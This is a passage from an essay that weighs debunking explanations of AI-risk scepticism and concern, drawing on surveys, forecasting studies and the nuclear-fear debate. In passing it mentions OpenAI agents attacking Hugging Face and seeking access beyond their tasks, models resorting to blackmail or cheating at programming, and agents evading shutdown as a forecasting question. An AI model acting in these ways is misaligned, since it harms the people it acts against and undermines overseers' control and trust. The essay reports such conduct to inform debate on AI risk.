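Money is the most obvious explanation for why people dismiss the risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) argues that many AI researchers and companies have a conflict of interest, because their salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI development going unobstructed. He compares them with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected climate concerns despite knowing better.

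Yampolskiy draws on Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which is meant to further understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves another purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting AI research funding. In 2018, Baum thought that much of the scepticism about superintelligence was honest debate, and noted that sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns as the tobacco industry had. But he warned that companies might start if regulation threatened their profits.

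Some executives have dismissed the risk, as this explanation predicts. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected their statements for The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models and whose value had grown about eightfold in two years. He said in 2023 that he knew how AI worked, "so there's nothing there", and compared it to a microwave oven.

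Lovely mainly addresses people who think the industry spreads fear to sell its products. If fear were so useful, he would expect more heads of Big Tech companies to spread it, but Elon Musk was the only current one who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. This counts against O'Sullivan's account of doom as a business strategy, at least for the largest firms. It doesn't show that the other heads dismissed the risk because of money. The best evidence that they did is a story Lovely takes from a book by the reporter Cade Metz. Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, and didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

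Sam Altman's case is harder to interpret. In early 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI had become very valuable, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Lovely suspects pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but accepts that Altman may have changed his mind as he saw how AI was developing. A reader suggested that Altman had exaggerated the danger while it attracted support and stopped when it no longer helped him. All three explanations fit the two statements. By September 2026 Altman was agreeing that the frontier needed pacing, so the pressures on him, whatever they were, didn't all favour reassurance.

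The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), emphasizes professional habit more. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

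If Krueger is right, anyone who is calm only because AI researchers are calm, as he once was, no longer has a reason to be. But he is reporting his own experience, and the habit he describes has some basis in evidence. Earlier forecasts of AI had failed, which gave researchers some reason to distrust bold ones. That lesson was mostly about timing, though. It had little to do with whether people could control a system as capable as they are, and it can't easily explain scepticism among people who entered the field after 2012.

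Wishful thinking might also lead some people to dismiss the risk. Yampolskiy mentions optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself. He also quotes Baum's suggestion that a machine able to outperform people threatens their sense of self-worth, which could lead some of them to reject information about it even if it is true. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, is more careful. He says that some of the objections he hears from technical audiences are, to put it charitably, wishful thinking, but that "others are more substantial".

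The last explanation is that people generalize from limited experience, which doesn't involve a wish. Turing imagined a man who has seen thousands of machines, each of which does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one, and who concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing thought many of the limits people saw in machines came from their small storage capacity.

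Yampolskiy lists a modern version of this argument, that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity and so is unlikely to do so. If any danger would come only from systems far more capable than past ones, we would expect humanity to have survived those 65 years whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the record should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

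### The six conditions again

The table applies the first five conditions for a sound debunking argument to these explanations, as strictly as to explanations of the worry.

| Condition | Money | Professional habit | Wishful thinking | Lack of precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A definite target | Partly met | Mostly met | Not met | Partly met |
| 2. A real cause | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
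| 3. An off-track cause | Probably met | Partly met | Probably met | Partly met |
| 4. No independent support | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 5. A proportionate conclusion | Not met | Mostly met | Not met | Mostly met |

Money may explain why Huang dismisses the risk, but Pinker and Thorstad dismiss it too, and they don't sell chips. Even for executives, most of the evidence that money has an effect is about what they say in public. To show that it also affects what they believe, a critic would have to compare them with people who know as much about AI but own no shares in AI companies.

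General research on motivated reasoning doesn't fill this gap. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias, reviews the experiments. People rate evidence roughly 8 to 16 per cent higher when it suits them, and when they choose what to read, they pick almost twice as many items that agree with them as items that don't. In one study, people with strong political views spent longer on arguments they disliked and used most of the extra time to criticise them. Knowing more about a subject usually doesn't reduce the bias. But most of these studies used simple tasks, often about politics, and they found the bias in people of all views. The essay points out that bias about AI could come from looking forward to a bright future, or from seeing oneself as brave enough "to look doom in the face". The research therefore gives us a reason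 to suspect everybody and doesn't help us decide between them.

Every explanation fails the fourth condition because sceptics also have first-order arguments. In his own survey, Yampolskiy names 35 objections to worrying about AI and classes only six as "biased", including Turing's. Most of the other 29 are about machines, or about what deserves attention first. LeCun, for instance, argues that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build a robot that pursued its goal so effectively, and extremely stupid to build it without obvious safeguards. Another sceptic, Alexander Kruel, argues that developers don't pick an AI at random from all possible minds, because a product that misunderstands what people mean won't survive testing or the market. Yampolskiy replies that most existing software has survived both and is still very poor.

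That is the right kind of reply, and PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a campaign group's summary of a later paper that Yampolskiy co-wrote, gives more like it. The group answers people who think AI can't have goals of its own with a claim that researchers can test: goals such as self-preservation may emerge in complex systems. It doesn't speculate about why those people hold their view.

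Some sceptical arguments have aged badly. A 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment called AI a largely incremental change and said that humans usually play a central role behind its most striking examples of autonomy. Anyone who still holds that view has to account for the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. They may be able to, since people had set the agents their impossible tasks. Either way, we can assess the argument without knowing anything about the think tank that published it.

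Other sceptical arguments have held up better. Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems are strong enough that anyone who relies on those theorems needs to answer them. A sceptic who has worked through his objections has grounds for her view other than money or habit, whatever first made her doubtful. The fourth condition may still hold for a sceptic who has heard only Huang's remarks about microwaves.

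### Calling people "in denial"

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He adapted the wording from discussions of climate change. He says "skepticism" is a fairer word when the systems don't exist yet, because the evidence is weaker. He also calls the sceptics very smart and ethical people.

But later he writes that it is difficult for a sharp mind to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On this view, a sceptic is either ignorant of the literature or probably not very sharp, so hardly any sceptic's doubts could count as evidence that the literature is unconvincing. This is Bulverism, even if AI turns out to be as dangerous as Yampolskiy fears.

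He also applies different standards to the two sides. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that facts aren't subject to a vote, and that if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5 they would all be wrong. That is true, but it applies equally to the consensus of AI safety researchers that he appeals to. He discounts the opinions of other AI researchers by calling them the "wrong experts".

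To his credit, Yampolskiy declares his own interests: he would benefit if his field flourished, and from not being exterminated. He suggests that juries of scientists from outside the field could judge the evidence. This is close to testing for rationalisation by asking people without the alleged bias what they think of the arguments. He has also had some provocation, since he quotes sceptics who called the worry "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and a "technopanic". Lewis had already noticed that either side can use debunking arguments against the other.

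Sometimes "in denial" is a fair description. A person who won't read METR's report on the attack because the subject upsets him is avoiding evidence, but someone who has read it and thinks better engineering will solve the problem merely disagrees about what the report means.

### Nuclear fear and nuclear calm

In the 1980s, psychiatrists offered diagnoses of people on both sides of the debate about nuclear technology. Robert DuPont, who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, thought opponents of nuclear power might have something like a phobia. According to The Press' *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), he called the fear "widespread, irrational, and aggressively exploited" by political opponents of nuclear electricity, and the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to find out whether people could overcome it.

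In Frontline's interview *Dr. Robert DuPont*, DuPont explained how he had reached this view. A journalist asked him to look at eleven years of television news about nuclear power, so he watched 13 hours of it. He was struck that the reports were about what had almost happened or could happen. He concluded that people fear nuclear power because they imagine a single huge disaster, somebody else controls the risk, the technology is unfamiliar, and they don't think they need it. He then visited plants and met the public.

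News reports can't show why a particular person opposed a particular power station. Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested the idea directly. They questioned 210 students about the Diablo Canyon plant in California and found no significant link between their attitudes to nuclear power and their anxiety about ageing, dependency or death. Protesters were less anxious about dependency than other students. Students who trusted what experts said about safety tended to be more accepting of nuclear power. The study was small, and someone can have a phobia of lifts without being anxious about death, so it doesn't refute DuPont. But it counts against him, and it is better evidence than 13 hours of television.

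Opinion also changed too fast for a permanent feature of human psychology to explain it alone. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 58 per cent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear power plant in their community in 1971, and only 28 per cent in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. DuPont would point to the news coverage, and he may be partly right, but the accident was also some evidence about nuclear plants.

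The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton worried about people who weren't frightened enough. Lifton (2025) defines psychic numbing as "the inability or disinclination to feel", and describes it in traumatised veterans of the Vietnam War. His earlier evidence came from his interviews with Hiroshima survivors (discussed in The New York Review of Books' review of his book). In his 1982 article *Beyond psychic numbing*, he turned from Hiroshima to the illusions behind preparations for nuclear war, and found some hope in the public's growing awareness. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, he also wrote that Western governments had tried to calm people with images of "nuclear normality".

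Lifton's interviews with survivors gave him good evidence that people go numb after living through something horrifying. But those interviews don't show why someone who has never seen a bomb is calm about nuclear war. That person might be numb, or might believe that deterrence works. Lifton told Public Seminar that people readily go numb about nuclear war because weapons on this scale are unprecedented. That makes his theory hard to test, because alarm and calm would both be natural responses to a great danger.

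DuPont and Lifton both thought that fear should match the danger. DuPont said it should fit "the facts of the risk", and in his work with drug users he tried to make people more afraid. Lifton said that some nuclear fear is appropriate, and that complacency means having too little fear of what is actually dangerous. Both therefore relied on a judgement about the danger itself. DuPont could call the fear irrational only because he thought the industry had an outstanding safety record, and Lifton could call the calm numb only because he thought the weapons might well destroy us.

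They could both be right, since a power station isn't a bomb. But people also gave opposite diagnoses of attitudes to nuclear war. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that America had experienced a "nuclear hysteria" in the early 1980s, when Lifton was trying to alert people to the danger. Deciding which of them was right required an estimate of the chance of a war, which further study of the public's feelings wouldn't have provided.

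In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, DuPont said that the American reaction was out of all proportion. In NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011), he mentioned people in California taking potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland against radioactive iodine. Their belief that they needed it is a much better target for his diagnosis, because it is specific and anyone can check it by measuring the radiation that reaches California.

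DuPont also told Frontline that repetition wears fear away however great the risk is. He said workers in nuclear plants were so unafraid that managers had to threaten to fire them to make them follow safety routines. If he is right, an engineer who has worked with language models for years and no longer finds them alarming may have learned that they are safe or simply got used to them.

### Is one side more exposed?

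The same standard can give different results for the two sides. People have claimed that one side of the dispute about AI risk does worse because of the money behind it, because of who chooses to study the risk, or because an unusual prediction carries the burden of proof.

Far more money depends on building AI than on warning about it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms when The Obsolete Newsletter published its collection, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risk. Given this incentive, an executive's reassurance is almost no evidence that AI is safe. If, hypothetically, executives would dismiss the danger 90 per cent of the time when AI is safe and 80 per cent of the time when it is dangerous, someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent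 after hearing a dismissal.

However, a company that wants to keep building AI can say either that the danger is imaginary or that it is real and the company should be the one to manage it. Baum compared this kind of professed concern to "greenwashing", in which polluters advertise their concern for the environment. Fear of distant dangers can also draw regulators away from present ones. O'Sullivan complains in Noema that governments have focused on speculative future systems, and gives Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as an example. So financial interest is a strong reason to discount executives who dismiss the risk, a weaker reason to discount those who express concern, and no reason to discount a philosopher on either side.

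Self-selection probably affects people who are concerned about AI risk more than people who dismiss it. Suppose 1,000 people read the case for AI catastrophe and 100 are convinced. Thirty of those 100 go to work on AI safety, and so do nine of the other 900. Of the field's 39 members, 77 per cent believe in the danger, although only 10 per cent of the readers do. The agreement that Yampolskiy calls a consensus could arise in this way.

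Selection can also reduce concern among AI engineers, because people who are afraid of AI may refuse to build it or may resign, as Coxon did. But people become AI engineers for many reasons, such as good pay and interesting problems, while worry is one of the main reasons for going into AI safety. This doesn't show that safety researchers are wrong, since they may also have learned something by studying the subject. To separate selection from learning, we would have to ask people for their estimates of the risk before they entered the field and again a few years later.

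The argument about the burden of proof treats what to believe and what to do as the same question. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so sceptics reasonably want strong evidence that one will, which means they give it a low prior probability. How low depends on what they compare AI with. Most new technologies haven't threatened our survival, but Krueger compares AI to our own species, whose cognitive abilities allowed it to outcompete many other species and drive them extinct.

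Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that doomsday scenarios involve a long chain of ifs and fail if any link fails. That is a good reason for a low estimate if there is only one chain. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. But if disaster could happen in three independent ways, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 9 per cent. Yampolskiy thinks there are infinitely many ways, but their number alone doesn't determine their combined probability.

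Yampolskiy says AI developers must show that their products are safe, as other manufacturers must. This is a rule about what people may sell, and a society can adopt it without believing that any particular product is dangerous. We require tests of new medicines even though we don't expect most of them to kill anyone. So a regulator can be right to ask for evidence of safety even if sceptics are right that nobody has proved the danger.

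### If we discount everybody's testimony

Someone who trusts neither side's motives might ignore what both of them say, which leaves her with her prior and the first-order arguments. The woman in the earlier example began at 10 per cent and went up to 25 when she learned that many informed people were concerned, which had a likelihood ratio of 3. If she also learns that many other informed people are unconcerned, and gives this a ratio of one half, she can multiply the two ratios, provided the pieces of evidence are independent.

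| Whose testimony she counts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of catastrophe | Most that halving the risk is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concerned only | 3 | 25% | 12.5% of the loss |
| Both sides | 1.5 | about 14% | about 7% |
| Neither side | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| The sceptics only | 1/2 | about 5% | about 2.6% |

She ends up at 25 per cent if she debunks only the sceptics, and at about 5 per cent if she debunks only the concerned. Most of that difference comes from which side she chose to be suspicious of, so she should apply the same standard to both.

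The last column shows how her estimate affects which measures she should support. A measure that halves a 10 per cent risk prevents the loss in 5 cases out of 100, so on average it is worth up to 5 per cent of what would be lost. If the risk is 25 per cent, halving it is worth up to 12.5 per cent. If the measure costs 3 per cent of what would be lost, she should support it at either estimate, so discrediting the people who are concerned makes no difference to her decision. If it costs 8 per cent, she should support it if she estimates the risk at 25 per cent and oppose it if she estimates the risk at 10 per cent.

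This assumes that the measure would halve the risk and that its cost includes any harm it does, such as delaying new medicines. It also assumes that we can put a value on human extinction, which is controversial. But it explains why "the experts are biased" isn't enough reason to do nothing. A person who ignores all the experts and still thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe has reason to pay a good deal to reduce it.

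For a sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent, the same measure, which halves the risk, is worth at most 0.05 per cent of what would be lost. He and the woman differ by a factor of a hundred before either has heard any arguments, and they can narrow the gap only by arguing about AI. The argument about AI that took her from 10 per cent to about 31 would make the measure worth up to about 15 per cent of the loss to her. An equally strong argument on the other side would take her from 10 per cent to less than 3, making the measure worth at most about 1.4 per cent.

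## Do the views of either side follow the evidence?

Whether argument ever narrows such a gap also matters for debunking, because it helps to show whether a belief has an off-track cause. If status anxiety or money alone determined someone's estimate of the risk, the estimate should stay the same when the evidence about AI changes, much as the volunteers in the electromagnetic trials kept reporting symptoms when the field was off.

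But a belief can also stay the same for good reasons. Someone who already expected AI to become good at programming learns little when it does. News about AI's capabilities may not change the view of someone whose doubts are about whether people can control it. And if someone starts from a very low estimate, a real change can be hard to notice.

People can also change their beliefs for bad reasons, such as because their friends did. Worry about extinction from AI has risen among American liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives, though both groups have seen the same AI systems. A better test is to ask people beforehand which observations would change their estimates, then check whether those observations do.

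### What the two sides say they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points at which opponents' stated reasons conflict. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests talk for two or three hours at a time, often about technology. In 491 of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, they found 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. On existential risk, they counted 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions.

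Language models did most of the work. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately summarised what each guest said about AI and split it into premises. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on without stating.

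The models next compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion from different speakers. They classified the two conclusions as inconsistent in 7,526 pairs. They then identified the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another disagreement.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun says that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy says that AI systems will keep modifying themselves, and that there is no second chance after an existential failure. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the countermeasures people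 found for earlier technologies tell us anything about a disaster nobody can recover from.

The table gives the results for existential risk, averaged over pairs. If people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns would match.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
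| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

So the two sides mostly disagree about how AI works and what it will do, and evidence can bear on both questions. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, which Koçak and colleagues allow for in their margins of error. They estimate the excess of causal disagreements at 11.5 percentage points, with a range of about 6 to 17.

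Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. In the November 2025 version, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In the June 2026 version, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they checked only the extraction, and they worked from summaries written by models, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries themselves. When comparing opponents, the first two models found the same conflict about 74 per cent of the time and traced it to exactly the same premises about 60 per cent of the time. The sample is also limited to guests Fridman chose to invite.

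Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the mechanisms that each side relied on. Few guests explained the other side's psychology. The optimists did so in four of their 101 catalogued chains of reasoning. In two, they said that fiction and culture have taught people to fear a robot takeover; in one, they blamed the status anxiety of men used to being the smartest person around; and in one, they compared talk of doom to a new religion. In another four, they said that fear of doom gets in the way of progress and can serve to control regulation, which is partly a claim about motives. By contrast, six chains rely on the claim that AI lacks the drives evolution gave us, the first-order half of Pinker's argument.

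Six of the pessimists' 115 chains are about complacency and denial. The optimists explain the fear in order to discredit it, whereas the pessimists say that people who don't take the danger seriously will build AI without enough safeguards. That makes denial one of the causes of the catastrophe they predict, so it belongs in a first-order argument, although the claim still needs evidence.

None of this shows what caused anyone's belief. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and that what people say need not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. The participants in Vavova's priming experiment would have talked about the data on pets, and a transcript would not have revealed the subliminal cues. Speakers gave slightly more premises for pessimistic conclusions than for optimistic ones (5.85 on average, against 5.47), which could be read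 as either rationalisation or thoroughness. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully on this podcast.

### Eight weeks of argument

Finding out whether beliefs change requires measuring them more than once, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with 22 people in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk. They were mostly AI safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by people in its circle.

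For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
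| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments had little to do with those three changes. The sceptics heard the case for concern at length, but their median estimate moved only as far as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would move it, which means they gave the case almost no weight as evidence.

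Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

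Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of how humans had driven large mammals extinct on most continents, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

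One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* suggested that concerned people need such arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. This reader also thought the superforecasters had less reason to be biased, since they had little to lose by moving their estimates to 2 or 3 per cent, whereas safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history. This is a version of the status argument, and it again needs evidence that the motive affects what the researchers believe.

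The study offers some hints of influences unrelated to AI. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This might be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers to notice important new information. The sceptics also worked longer and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. If temperament determines how seriously people take an unusual argument, it could be an off-track cause on both sides. But nobody measured the participants' temperament, and the organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't infer much about anyone else from them.

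### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Krueger complained that researchers who dismissed the risk often didn't know the case for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives him some support. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, which doesn't fit the detailed results and may be the share who knew the idea fairly well.) The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

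Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people will be able to switch off, and thought catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The division isn't clean, since 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed such risks are overstated.

Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also go looking for the arguments, and those who think the subject is silly may not read about it. The sample could also exaggerate the link, because about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the ideas and held the strongest views. Most of these researchers came through a single AI safety fellowship.

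An experiment can distinguish between these possibilities. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an article on AI that avoided existential risk. The design is suitable, but each text had fewer than 30 readers on average, so the study could reliably detect only a large effect.

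Rosenberg and colleagues' results suggest that ignorance doesn't fully explain scepticism about AI risk. Their sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could state the other side's case, and still put the risk close to 0.1 per cent. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew less than other respondents about some standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could say that these researchers worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Anyone who thinks a correlation between ignorance and scepticism discredits the sceptics has to explain why this finding doesn't discredit the people who are concerned.

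### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the experts' forecast was about five years too late and the superforecasters' about ten. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

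The less worried group therefore did worse, but both groups underestimated progress, and experts may still be doing so. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts that the Institute now surveys regularly. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares, who are concerned about AI risk, didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly. That counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's understanding of how AI develops, even if some of their other predictions turn out to be right.

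People who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its danger, because the second estimate may depend little on the first. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, becoming certain that such AI is coming should raise their estimate only to about 0.13 per cent. The same calculation raises the concerned group's estimate from 20 per cent to about 23. (These are medians, so the calculation may not fit any individual.) Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, and an AI's medal in mathematics provides little evidence about that.

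The speed of AI progress could still matter in two ways. If powerful AI arrives sooner, people will have less time to prepare for it. And sceptics who assumed that the world changes slowly have reason to trust that assumption less, including when they judge the risk of extinction, because AI has progressed much faster than they predicted.

Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe in the same way, and the forecasts don't show how much of a person's uncertainty is plain ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star, and up to four might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably answer one in six. If asked whether a star could come up, you might answer four in six. Two people with the same evidence about AI could give very different numbers because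 they treat what they don't know differently, without either being biased.

People have revised their estimates of the danger in both directions. The concerned group's median fell in 2023, while five of the eleven sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Outside the study, Schmidt has become more worried than he was in 2016.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a stricter test. The sceptics of 2023 mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them. The attack was much closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though it wasn't the finding described in their METR question, because breaking into a company doesn't show that agents can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

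We shouldn't expect a sceptic's estimate to jump. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic whose estimate is 1 per cent and who finds an informative question with a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise his estimate to about 3.4 per cent and a "no" would lower it to about 0.4 per cent. But if he asked for a demonstration, got one and didn't change his estimate at all, he would need to explain how it differed from what he had asked for. If he didn't, we would have some reason to suspect that his belief doesn't depend on the evidence. The same goes for a concerned person who lowered her estimate because governments were paying attention but doesn't raise it after they stop.

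### Are stories of doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think that no evidence could count against one influential version of the worry about AI risk. They are criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that AIs trained by present methods will acquire strange preferences and, once they are powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's bad behavior as a sign of alien drives, but explain its good behavior by saying that its makers trained it to seem friendly. The Mechanize founders say the same reasoning would let us suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone.

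Some critics call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because, they say, it makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. This objection is about the theory, not why people accept it, so it isn't a debunking argument. But it would help a debunker if it were correct, because people can't be following the evidence when they apply a theory that fits every possible observation.

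Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples fit human drives better than alien ones, because the behaviour is recognisably human. The examples include models that resort to blackmail or cheat at programming, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". One reader of the essay replied that a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That seems right, and it means the objection weakens the book's explanation more than its conclusion.

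Their other main objection is to the book's comparison of training with evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only indirectly, through genes, which don't carry what a person learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts a neural network's connections directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it is more like bringing up a child, and we can usually predict what a culture's children will come to find immoral. This is a first-order argument that AI's makers will mostly get the motives they train for.

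The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that the theory is about machines that could win a conflict with us. A machine that would lose has reason to behave well whatever it wants, provided it can plan that far ahead, so good behaviour now is weak evidence about later behaviour. Similarly, pedestrians who cross a footbridge safely don't refute an engineer who says it will collapse under a train, but we can check her claim by testing the steel.

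The separate steps of the case for AI catastrophe can be tested too. Researchers can test whether training produces goals that nobody intended, and whether models behave differently when they think no one is watching. Instrumental convergence predicts that capable agents will seek access and resources that help with their tasks. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay.

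Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that if bad behaviour is evidence of danger, its absence is evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks a serious incident this year is 30 per cent likely if AI is on course for catastrophe and 10 per cent likely if it isn't. An incident should raise her estimate to about 43 per cent, and a quiet year should lower it to about 16 per cent. If she would raise her estimate after an incident but not lower it after a quiet year, Barnett and colleagues' complaint applies to her.

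The charge doesn't apply to the concerned participants in the 2023 study, who said they would worry less if evaluators had still not found dangerous capabilities by 2030. So even if the charge is fair to one book, it may be unfair to many people with the same worry.

Barnett and colleagues' own view needs the same test. They expect developers to make AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A year without incidents fits this view, and so does a year of incidents whose causes developers fix. The view does rule out some outcomes, such as failures that become more serious with each generation of models despite the fixes. The failures that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might be the start of such a trend. But OpenAI found them before release, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, so they could reasonably count the case in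 their favour.
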